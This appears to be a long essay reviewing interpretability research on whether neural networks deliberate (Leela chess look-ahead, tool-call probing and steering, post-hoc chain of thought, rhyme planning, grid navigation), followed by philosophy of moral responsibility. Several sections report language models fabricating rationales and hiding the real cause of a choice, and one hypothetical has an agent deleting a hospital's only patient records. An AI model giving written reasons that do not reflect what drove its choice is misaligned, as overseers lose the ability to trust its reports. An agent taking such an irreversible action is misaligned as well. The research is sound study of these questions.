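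They also found that one attention head, a component that carries information between squares, often carries this information from the third move's square to the first's. This connection is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 connections in the same head. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. In the heads for the piece that would make the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of the square where it would land. If a rook would land on h4, for example, this hid what it would attack from there. The block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose winning line went beyond the third move. Leela's choice therefore depends on what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

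A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on hard puzzles with a single best line, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply was not to the same square as the first move. The results are strong evidence that Leela predicts later moves. They don't show whether it has a second option to compare, because the researchers followed only one line per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several.

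### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up that question with the same network. He looked for puzzles in which Leela had two plausible lines, A and B. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and then give the opponent's reply and its own next move at least 70% each. He left out puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate, because Leela seems to process those differently. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that he could disturb one line without touching the squares of the other. About 600 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions.

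Cruz used the same copying method. Disturbing the square of line B's first move consistently raised the odds of line A's first move. Disturbing the square of B's third move often did the same, and the effects also ran from A to B. Cruz reports these effects as curves for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles rather than as an overall rate of switching. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, partly because the network had already split its probability between two moves.

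Some of this is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers one raises the others. If A and B share the probability equally and a disturbance halves the weight on B, A rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even if nothing about A has changed. The experiment is informative because B's third move affects the present choice at all, not because A rises. If Leela followed only line A, damage to a square that matters two turns into line B should make no difference. Testing the delivery robot required this kind of experiment, in which the prediction for the left turn stays the same and the experimenter changes what lies to the right.

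The head that carries information back from the third move also seemed to work on each line separately, with little information passing between them. That suggests the network evaluates the two lines in parallel and combines the results only when it assigns probabilities to moves. Cruz found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, though they were faint by then. He accepts that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. That distinction may matter less for the deliberation test than it seems, because even a learned pattern counts as a prediction in the sense the test requires if it links a future square to a present move and the link weakens when the future square's content changes.

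### Finding the right move and playing another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first in the middle of the network but not at the end. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which Leela, once shown the first move, gave each of its later moves a probability above 50%.

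In one example, the winning move sacrifices the queen on c8 and forces checkmate. The network plays a capture on a7 instead, which loses.

| | Queen sacrifice | Capture on a7 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 61.5% | 12.4% |
| Layer 13 | 54.1% | 23.1% |
| Final output | 28.7% | 63.7% |

The network still seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles, which makes it less likely that the right move leads in the middle layers by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found similar results. The third move's square was still unusually important, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By the researchers' criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the positions they could test.

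They also tested whether look-ahead had produced the solution, using puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still led in layer 13, just before the end. When they cut the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut every other connection in the head. Cutting a second, similar connection as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information can travel by other routes. Still, the network may have used simpler cues to find the winning move in many of the remaining puzzles.

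Leela has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing from a position. The experimenters compared moves by making each one on the board and running the network again on the new position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. In the example, it was almost 100% after the queen sacrifice and 0.3% after the capture on a7, but only 12% at the original position. Across all forgotten puzzles, it averaged 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the correct one. The 97.0% therefore shows that the network usually rates the better position higher once the move has been made, but not that it had already identified the better move when it chose.

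### A preference for safety

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the first move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play. They measured how each layer's favoured moves would affect four things, including the safety of the player's own king and the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers tended to favour attack, and late layers shifted towards defence.

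They then found a direction in the network's activity that makes it favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the opposite way in layer 13. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

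The 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the preference for safety was holding back. On the general set, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a push towards aggression will sometimes produce the right move by itself. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed at layer 2 instead, they got better evidence of an override. In the forgotten puzzles this push recovered, the probabilities in the middle layers barely changed, and about three quarters of the gain for the winning move appeared in the final layer, where most of the forgetting happens.

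The late layers help in full games. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full version had a rating of 2268 and the one that stopped a layer early had 1670. Training did not reward the mistakes. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its effort went to the winning move. Such positions were probably absent from training, so the network seems to have applied a rule of caution that works in ordinary games. With the search on, Leela played the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after examining eight positions and in 99.1% with a limit of 2,048. An investigator could therefore find that the complete engine acts on its look-ahead in a position where the network alone does not.

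### Influence without control

In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move ended with a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the look-ahead connection reduced this to 1.0%, so the look-ahead had a causal effect on the output. But if the network always plays its most probable move, it plays the same wrong move with or without the connection. In that case, by List's criterion, the look-ahead made no difference to the action. To meet the control condition, a process has to be able to change which action the system takes, not just the probabilities.

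A cautious player who notices a sacrifice, distrusts it and plays safe may still have deliberated, weighing the look-ahead against caution. That depends on whether the caution takes into account where the safe move leads. The capture on a7 looks safe but leaves the player in a lost position. Sandmann and colleagues say that they don't know how the network implements the preference. An experimenter could alter a forgotten puzzle so that the safe-looking move immediately loses the queen. If Leela then switches, it is predicting at least the next turn for both moves, and if it doesn't, the preference works more like a habit.

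The five studies support different parts of the deliberation test.

| Study | Options | Predicted results | Comparison | Comparison causes action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Alternative routes, in examples | Yes | In examples only | The plan does; the comparison is untested |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Two routes at once | Yes, but not their cost | Yes, by strength of activity | Good evidence |
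| Jenner and colleagues | One line only | Yes | Not tested | Look-ahead strongly affects the odds |
| Cruz | Two lines at once | Yes | Probably, in the final probabilities | Some evidence, in close choices |
| Sandmann and colleagues | The solution and a rival move | Yes, for the solution | Unclear | Look-ahead often fails to decide the move |

The Sokoban network more plausibly passes the whole test. Its paths compete, and rewriting them changes what the agent does. Its crude ranking of routes may lead to odd choices, but that doesn't show that it fails to compare them. Leela looks ahead in a much harder game, but its look-ahead determines the move in some positions and is outweighed in others, even though the same connections operate in both.

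Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that the look-ahead controlled a particular move. To find out why a system took a particular harmful action, an investigator has to recreate the situation, intervene on the system's predictions and see whether the action changes. This is at least possible with a network, if someone has kept the weights and a record of the input.

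## Evidence from inside language models

Language models often write down the options they are considering, whereas researchers had to examine the internals of a chess network to find out which moves it was considering. For example, when asked about a recent election, a model with a search tool may write that it could search or answer from memory, that its memory could be out of date, and that it will therefore search. That passage seems to contain every part of the deliberation test, unless the model would have searched regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

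A model that settles on an action before writing its reasons might still have deliberated. The chess model Leela seems to weigh two lines of play in a single pass through its network, and a language model could do something similar while it reads the prompt. Finding that the choice came first therefore weakens the written reasons as evidence of deliberation, but it doesn't rule deliberation out.

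### Predicting a tool call

Most research on this question uses small open-weight models, because anyone can record and change their internal activity. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two such models that reason in text before they answer, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They gave the models requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, along with descriptions of the available tools. Not every request should lead to a tool call, for instance because sometimes no tool fits. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before the first word of its reasoning, and trained a simple probe to predict from that activity whether the model would call a tool.

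They evaluated the probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to a tool call than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Suppose two requests that led to calls scored 0.9 and 0.4, and two that didn't scored 0.6 and 0.2. The probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

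Predictions made before any reasoning had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.9 in the other. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. Unrelated yes-or-no predictions would agree about half the time, so the early signal is strong, but the reasoning could still have changed the outcome in some cases.

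A high AUC can also mean that the choice is easy to predict from the prompt. In When2Call, the list of tools is sometimes empty, which makes a tool call unlikely. A probe that detects whether the list includes a suitable tool would score well even if the model had not yet made its choice.

### Steering the call

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activity before tool calls and subtracted the average activity before other responses. Adding this difference to the network's activity pushes the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away. This technique, called steering, changed what the models did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test set. The rates below are for the strongest push, with 100 requests for each figure.

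| Model and test set | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A similar-sized push in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed nothing, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the network.

The steered models often made up reasons for the new action. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it produced a rationale for setting the volume to 100, and did so. Two other language models classified the reasoning behind the calls that steering added for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They agreed about 58 of these calls, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts,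 settings or user wishes. When steering prevented a call, the same model more often hedged at length. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it searched straight away without steering. With steering, it questioned in its reasoning whether it needed to know the state, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

Some of the steering's effect probably passed through the reasoning text, even though these examples make the text look like an afterthought. Steering was less effective when Qwen3-4B responded without reasoning. The strongest push then added calls for 29% of the When2Call requests, instead of 62%. The researchers applied the push at every step, so longer responses gave it more chances to act, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

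It is also unclear what the direction represents. It might stand for "call a tool" or for "one of these tools will do the job". The second reading fits the "Baby Shark" case, where the model starts to treat a volume control as a way to play a song. If that reading is right, the experimenters changed what the model expected a call to achieve, and its action changed accordingly, which is how a deliberating system should behave.

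The study therefore partly supports the deliberation test. Both options are available, since the models call tools for some requests and not for others, and the models often compare the options in their text. Something that the probe can detect before the text also influences the action. But the experiments don't show that the models predict the outcome of each option, or that comparing those predictions causes the call. Bush and colleagues' interventions on the Sokoban network didn't show either of these things.

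### Answers before reasons

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar experiments on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models reason step by step when prompted, but lack the training in doing so that "reasoning models" receive. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of some objects. The AUC before reasoning was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

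| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning helped the most. One would expect this if the model works out those answers as it writes. The near-perfect score on anachronisms is less surprising. In one sentence, a man at the battle of Iwo Jima talks into an iPhone, and a model that has noticed the iPhone has little left to work out.

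For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the model nearly always gave the same answer without its reasoning, but usually changed it when the altered reasoning implied the opposite. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly". On the sport task, the probe predicted the answer very well, yet removing the reasoning changed half of the answers. This shows that a probe can predict an answer that still depends on the reasoning. The sport result was an exception, since no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

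Steering changed answers here as well, and did so more often than pushes of the same size in random directions. The steered models sometimes invented facts. One defended a sentence about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases they stated correct facts and drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible, so its answer evidently changed without any help from its written reasons. But Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, and so may have acted on the answer directly and not on an earlier decision.

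The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was still above 0.9, and steering made almost no difference on any task. They suggest that reasoning models settle their answers mostly during the reasoning, though the steering method may also have been too weak for this model.

None of these tasks requires every part of deliberation. A model choosing between "yes" and "no" does not need to predict what would follow from each answer, just as an ensemble of classifiers does not need to when choosing between "dog" and "cat". The findings bear only on the control condition, and they suggest that on easy questions the written comparison often makes no difference to the answer.

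### Deciding when to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a different result. Its model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak now or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the points in the data. A probe that always predicted silence would therefore be right about 87% of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5, so AUC is a better measure than accuracy.

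Unlike the tool-call study, this one measured how well the prompt alone predicts the model's decision. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached an AUC of 0.631. A probe of the network's activity before reasoning reached 0.664, hardly any better. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 by the end. A probe at the same early point reached 0.997 on a version of the model that the researchers trained to decide without reasoning.

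Another probe classified the problem in the conversation as one of five kinds, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. It was right about half the time before the reasoning but only a third of the time after it. So the model seems to represent the problem early and to determine only later whether to mention it.

Mendi and Bent then changed the reasoning itself. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have kept quiet, compared with 23% when it reasoned. It also missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect comes from breaking the usual format. The first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions back towards those the model made with all of it, an effect Mendi and Bent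 call modest but reliable.

This is better evidence for the control condition than the steering experiments provide, because the content of the reasoning affected the action. It is weak evidence that the model predicted results, since a model could go straight from "the group has the wrong deadline" to speaking, without considering what would happen if it stayed silent. The late rise also comes from only 196 short, reconstructed conversations, and the researchers found a modest early signal in full ones.

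Arithmetic is an even clearer case of an answer that takes shape during the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small Qwen models partway through school maths problems and asked for the answer. On problems they eventually got right, the models could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. A model can't be rationalising an answer it hasn't worked out yet. The same study found that a model given a finished piece of reasoning mostly follows the answer written at the end. Experiments that swap in altered reasoning may therefore show how a model reads a text rather than how it would have reached its own answer. Cox and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping explicit answers out of the misleading reasoning they swapped in.

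### The option about to be mentioned

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) argues that researchers can mistake information about a model's next word for a decision. Just before a model writes "tunnel", its internal activity must encode that word, whether the model is about to recommend the tunnel or dismiss it. Han, Kim and Jeon gave two models puzzles with several named candidates and examined each model's activity just before it first mentioned a wrong one. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

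With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. The final answer became easy to read only as the model was about to write it. The probe got it right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before.

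This objection applies mainly to probes late in the reasoning. Mendi and Bent's model writes its decision immediately after it stops reasoning, so the AUC of 0.976 might partly reflect the next word. The decision could have existed earlier in a form that the probe missed. The objection applies less to the early probes in the tool-call and yes-or-no studies, because the answer was not the next word.

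Han and colleagues also found a case with the opposite result. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions and let it reason at length. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe by only 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe at once, and they say they can't tell which change reversed the result.

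In one exploratory test on the puzzles, they replaced the network's activity just before one candidate's name with its activity just before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. The candidates are possible answers to a puzzle, not actions with results, but the test is still relevant to checking the control condition because it shows that an intervention can change which option a model mentions without changing its choice.

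### A leaning or a settled choice

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they asked the models to do and when they applied the probe.

| Study | Choice | Position of the probe | Other explanation for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Call a tool or not | Before and during reasoning | The prompt shows whether a suitable tool exists |
| Cox and colleagues | Answer yes or no | Before reasoning | The question is easy once the model has read it |
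| Mendi and Bent | Speak or stay silent | Before, during and after reasoning | At the end, the decision is the next thing the model writes |
| Han and colleagues | Pick one of several candidates | Mostly just before a candidate's name | The name is the next thing the model writes |

A leaning makes one choice more likely but, unlike a settled choice, gives way to good reasons against it. Running the model several times on the same prompt can help tell the two apart. The model's activity before its first word depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in every run. If the model calls a tool in six runs out of ten, that activity can't have settled the choice, however well a probe predicts the more common one. Ten identical results would not prove that the choice was settled early, because a model that adds up a bill correctly also reaches the same total every time.

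Another test is to steer the model only before it starts to reason. If the early state determines the choice, that should be enough to change it. Neither steering study ran this test. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the response, and Cox and colleagues started steering after the prompt and didn't stop.

The most direct test of whether a model has already settled on a choice is to change the facts while it is reasoning. Suppose a model has started to reason about calling a weather service, and the experimenter inserts a notice that the service is down. If its choice is still tentative, the model should look for another way to answer. If it calls the service anyway, either the choice was settled or the model failed to take in the notice. To tell these apart, the experimenter should also check that the model responds correctly when the notice is in the prompt from the start. The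 misleading reasoning in Cox and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. Gemma 2 9B changed 70% of its answers about anachronisms and 18% of its answers about social behaviour. By that standard, its choices were mostly tentative on anachronisms and firmer on social behaviour.

A choice may also become settled during the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of each answer as models reasoned. They found that the models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the models there shortened their reasoning by up to 55% and hardly affected their performance. The steps after that point seem not to contribute to the answer, but the earlier ones may. A new fact could still change the answer after it stabilizes, so this point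 doesn't quite mark a settled choice.

Experimenters can also sometimes introduce the cause of a model's preference themselves. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) puts a hint in the prompt and looks for models that argue for the hinted option without acknowledging the hint. If a model no longer chooses that option when the hint is removed, its written comparison left out something that determined its choice.

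### Planning a rhyme

If a model can have a leaning before it writes, it may also be able to compare options without writing them down. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted activity for a rhyme they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

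This is good evidence that the model represents two options, and that these representations control both the last word and the words leading up to it. It is less certain that the model predicts the result of each option and compares them. The word with the stronger representation might simply win, as with the paths in the Sokoban network, or the model might prefer "rabbit" because it suits a line about a carrot. An experimenter could replace the carrot with a cigarette, which keeps the rhyme and makes "habit" the better ending. If the model then switched to "habit", its ranking would depend on how well each ending fits. Even this might only reflect how often cigarettes and habits appear together in text.

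Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two conditions for planning. A model must represent a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words that come before. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin", but this meets only the first condition, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was. "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test, because the model has to choose "an" over "a" to suit "accountant".

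Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the activity for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying it helped models that had got the answer wrong. Suppression hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, perhaps because models write "a" by default. In rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance, but the researchers found little sign that the rhyme influenced the words leading up to it.

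Other researchers disagree about how common rhyme planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Their methods may explain the difference. The first study steered the models by adding an average signal for a rhyme, whereas Ma and Rui replaced the activity at one point with activity from a different couplet. Adding a signal shows that a model can use it when it is supplied, but doesn't show that the model normally does so. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen got their Qwen models to plan further ahead by steering them towards chosen words in prose.

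A model can plan for a particular word in advance without deliberating. "Accountant" is the only candidate in its sentence, so the model doesn't have to weigh it against other words.

### Finding the way through a grid

Choosing a move in a maze is closer to ordinary action than choosing a rhyme. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, itself and the goal. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, reasoning briefly before each move.

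The researchers measured how often the model chose a move that lay on a shortest route to the goal. It did so 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These results are good evidence that the model is goal-directed, since it heads for the goal wherever the goal is.

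Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only 2.8% of its moves in these grids were wrong, but 75% of those took it closer to the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. This preference isn't a mistake, since the paths are equally short, but comparing them only by distance to the goal wouldn't produce it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

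### Whose map is it?

A wrong move might be a sensible choice based on a faulty picture of the grid. To test this, the researchers trained a probe to read each square's contents from the network's activity just before it reasoned. The probe got around 70% of the squares right. It usually found the goal but tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal too. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in sparse ones. They conclude that many of the errors came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

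Some of those matches must be luck. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are correct, so a random move has a 50% chance of fitting the decoded map. More importantly, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, but only 82.5% were right on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, well over half were right on the real grid. The model can still consult the grid in its prompt while it reasons, so it may be acting on better information than the probe recovers.

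Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal made the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grid did. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model plans with a blurred map. But allowing more positions also makes the test easier, because each extra position can make another move count as right.

They also used a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of the first four moves were better after reasoning, but longer sequences were easier to predict before it. Before reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% during reasoning. Reasoning seems to turn a rough picture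 of the whole route into a clearer choice of the next move.

The decoded sequences may not be plans that the model stores and follows. The model reasons again before every move, so it chooses the fifth move in a later round of reasoning than the one the decoder used. A decoder could also predict moves much better than chance from only the rough direction of the goal, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

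To test whether the information affects the model's choice, the researchers copied activity into one run from another in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The two grids in each pair called for different moves, and the model had solved both correctly. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but only at the grid symbols or at the last token before the move. Copying at the grid symbols is much like showing the model a different grid, and copying at the last token is much like giving it a finished decision. Neither intervention isolates a prediction about where a particular move would lead.

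GPT-OSS-20B therefore has four moves in each square and some internal information about where it is and where it needs to go. The experiments don't show that it represents more than one route, or that it compares them. An experimenter could look for such a comparison in the written reasoning. If the model writes that the upper route takes eight moves and the lower one twelve, the experimenter could change "eight" to "eighteen", leave the grid unchanged and let the model continue. A model that acts on the comparison should take the lower route, unless it checks the grid again and notices the mistake.

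## Whether deliberation makes a system responsible

Suppose an experiment of that kind shows that a software agent compared two actions and, because of the comparison, deleted a hospital's only copy of its patient records. The hospital will want to know whom to blame. The ways people blame each other count against the view that comparing options is enough for responsibility, which would make this agent to blame. They also count against the view that responsibility requires a comparison, so that a system that never compares options can't be responsible for anything.

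### Blame without a comparison

People often blame someone for failing to consider an option. Suppose a man goes to bed with a pan on a lit stove because he never thinks about whether to turn the stove off. If he had thought about it, he would have turned it off, but his neighbours still blame him for the resulting fire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a doctor who honestly believes that a drug has no harmful side effects. The literature sent to the doctor warns that the drug is dangerous for people with a certain heart condition, but the doctor was too lazy to read it, and a patient with that condition dies. The patient's family will complain that the doctor never weighed the risk of death.

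Someone who thinks responsibility requires comparing options could look for an earlier comparison. This works for a drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian, if he chose to drink knowing he would have to drive home. It doesn't work for the man with the pan, who never decided to become forgetful. He may once have compared gas stoves with electric ones, but people don't blame him for that.

The criminal law also punishes people who did not deliberate. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and were not. In many of those states, premeditation raises a killing from second-degree to first-degree murder, but someone who kills on a sudden impulse is still guilty of murder if they meant to kill. Premeditation therefore affects only how serious the offence is. Praise does not require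 deliberation either. Sue, who jumped into a river to save a child without weighing the pros and cons, deserves at least as much credit as someone who worked out the odds before jumping in.

People blame a man who forgets a pan on the stove, but not a smoke alarm, for failing to think of the stove. The man could have thought of it, since he usually checks the stove and responds to reminders. Negligence seems to require the ability to notice an option and act on it, even if the person didn't use that ability. An AI system's behavior on other occasions may therefore matter more than whether it deliberated on this one. A software agent that usually checks for a backup before deleting files but skipped the check this time resembles the man, while one that can't represent the possibility that a file is the only copy is more like the smoke alarm.

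### Jones, Black and Luther

Perhaps a responsible agent needs only to have had an alternative, whether or not it considered one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. People seem to rely on this principle when they make excuses such as "I had no choice". Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that the principle is false.

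Frankfurt begins with Jones, who has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt doesn't hold him responsible. In another version, the threat would have been enough to make Jones act, but he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part. Frankfurt holds this Jones fully responsible. The frightened Jones is excused because the threat moved him to act, not simply because he had no way out, since the other Jones couldn't have resisted the threat either.

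One could object that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt adds Black, who wants Jones to do something and can tell from his face what he is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide not to do it, Black will manipulate his brain to change the decision. Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but it would be strange to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

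*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply known as the flicker of freedom. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Jones could have given a different sign, so he had a small alternative. But it is hard to see how the ability to give a different sign could make Jones responsible for what he did. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* objects that Frankfurt's story gives people who already think responsibility requires an alternative no reason to change their minds. That may be true, but the objection gives everyone else no reason to accept the principle.

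Frankfurt's argument weakens the deliberation test less than it weakens the principle, because Jones can still represent and compare two options when one is unavailable, like the locked door in van Inwagen's example. The argument even supports the control condition, because Jones's responsibility depends on what actually moved him. But Black's presence could mislead an experimenter. If the experimenter reversed the result of Jones's comparison, Black would step in and Jones would do the same thing, so the comparison would seem to have had no effect. The same would happen with the software agent if the hospital ran a second program that deleted the files whenever the agent declined to, so the experimenter would need to switch off that program before testing the agent.

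In 1521, when Martin Luther had to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett points out that we regard this as a free choice, and as Luther's own, despite his apparent inability to act otherwise. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. In List's view, Luther therefore had two options and firmly rejected one.

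In the same speech, Luther said he would recant if someone convinced him by scripture or plain reason. A man who refused under hypnosis would have kept refusing whatever anyone showed him. This difference seems to matter more than whether Luther "could" have recanted.

### Responding to reasons

The philosopher John Martin Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's conclusion. He and Mark Ravizza later developed the theory that responsibility depends on the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as ordinary practical reasoning or a compulsion. On this theory, Black's device doesn't affect whether Jones is responsible, because it is not part of the mechanism that produces Jones's action.

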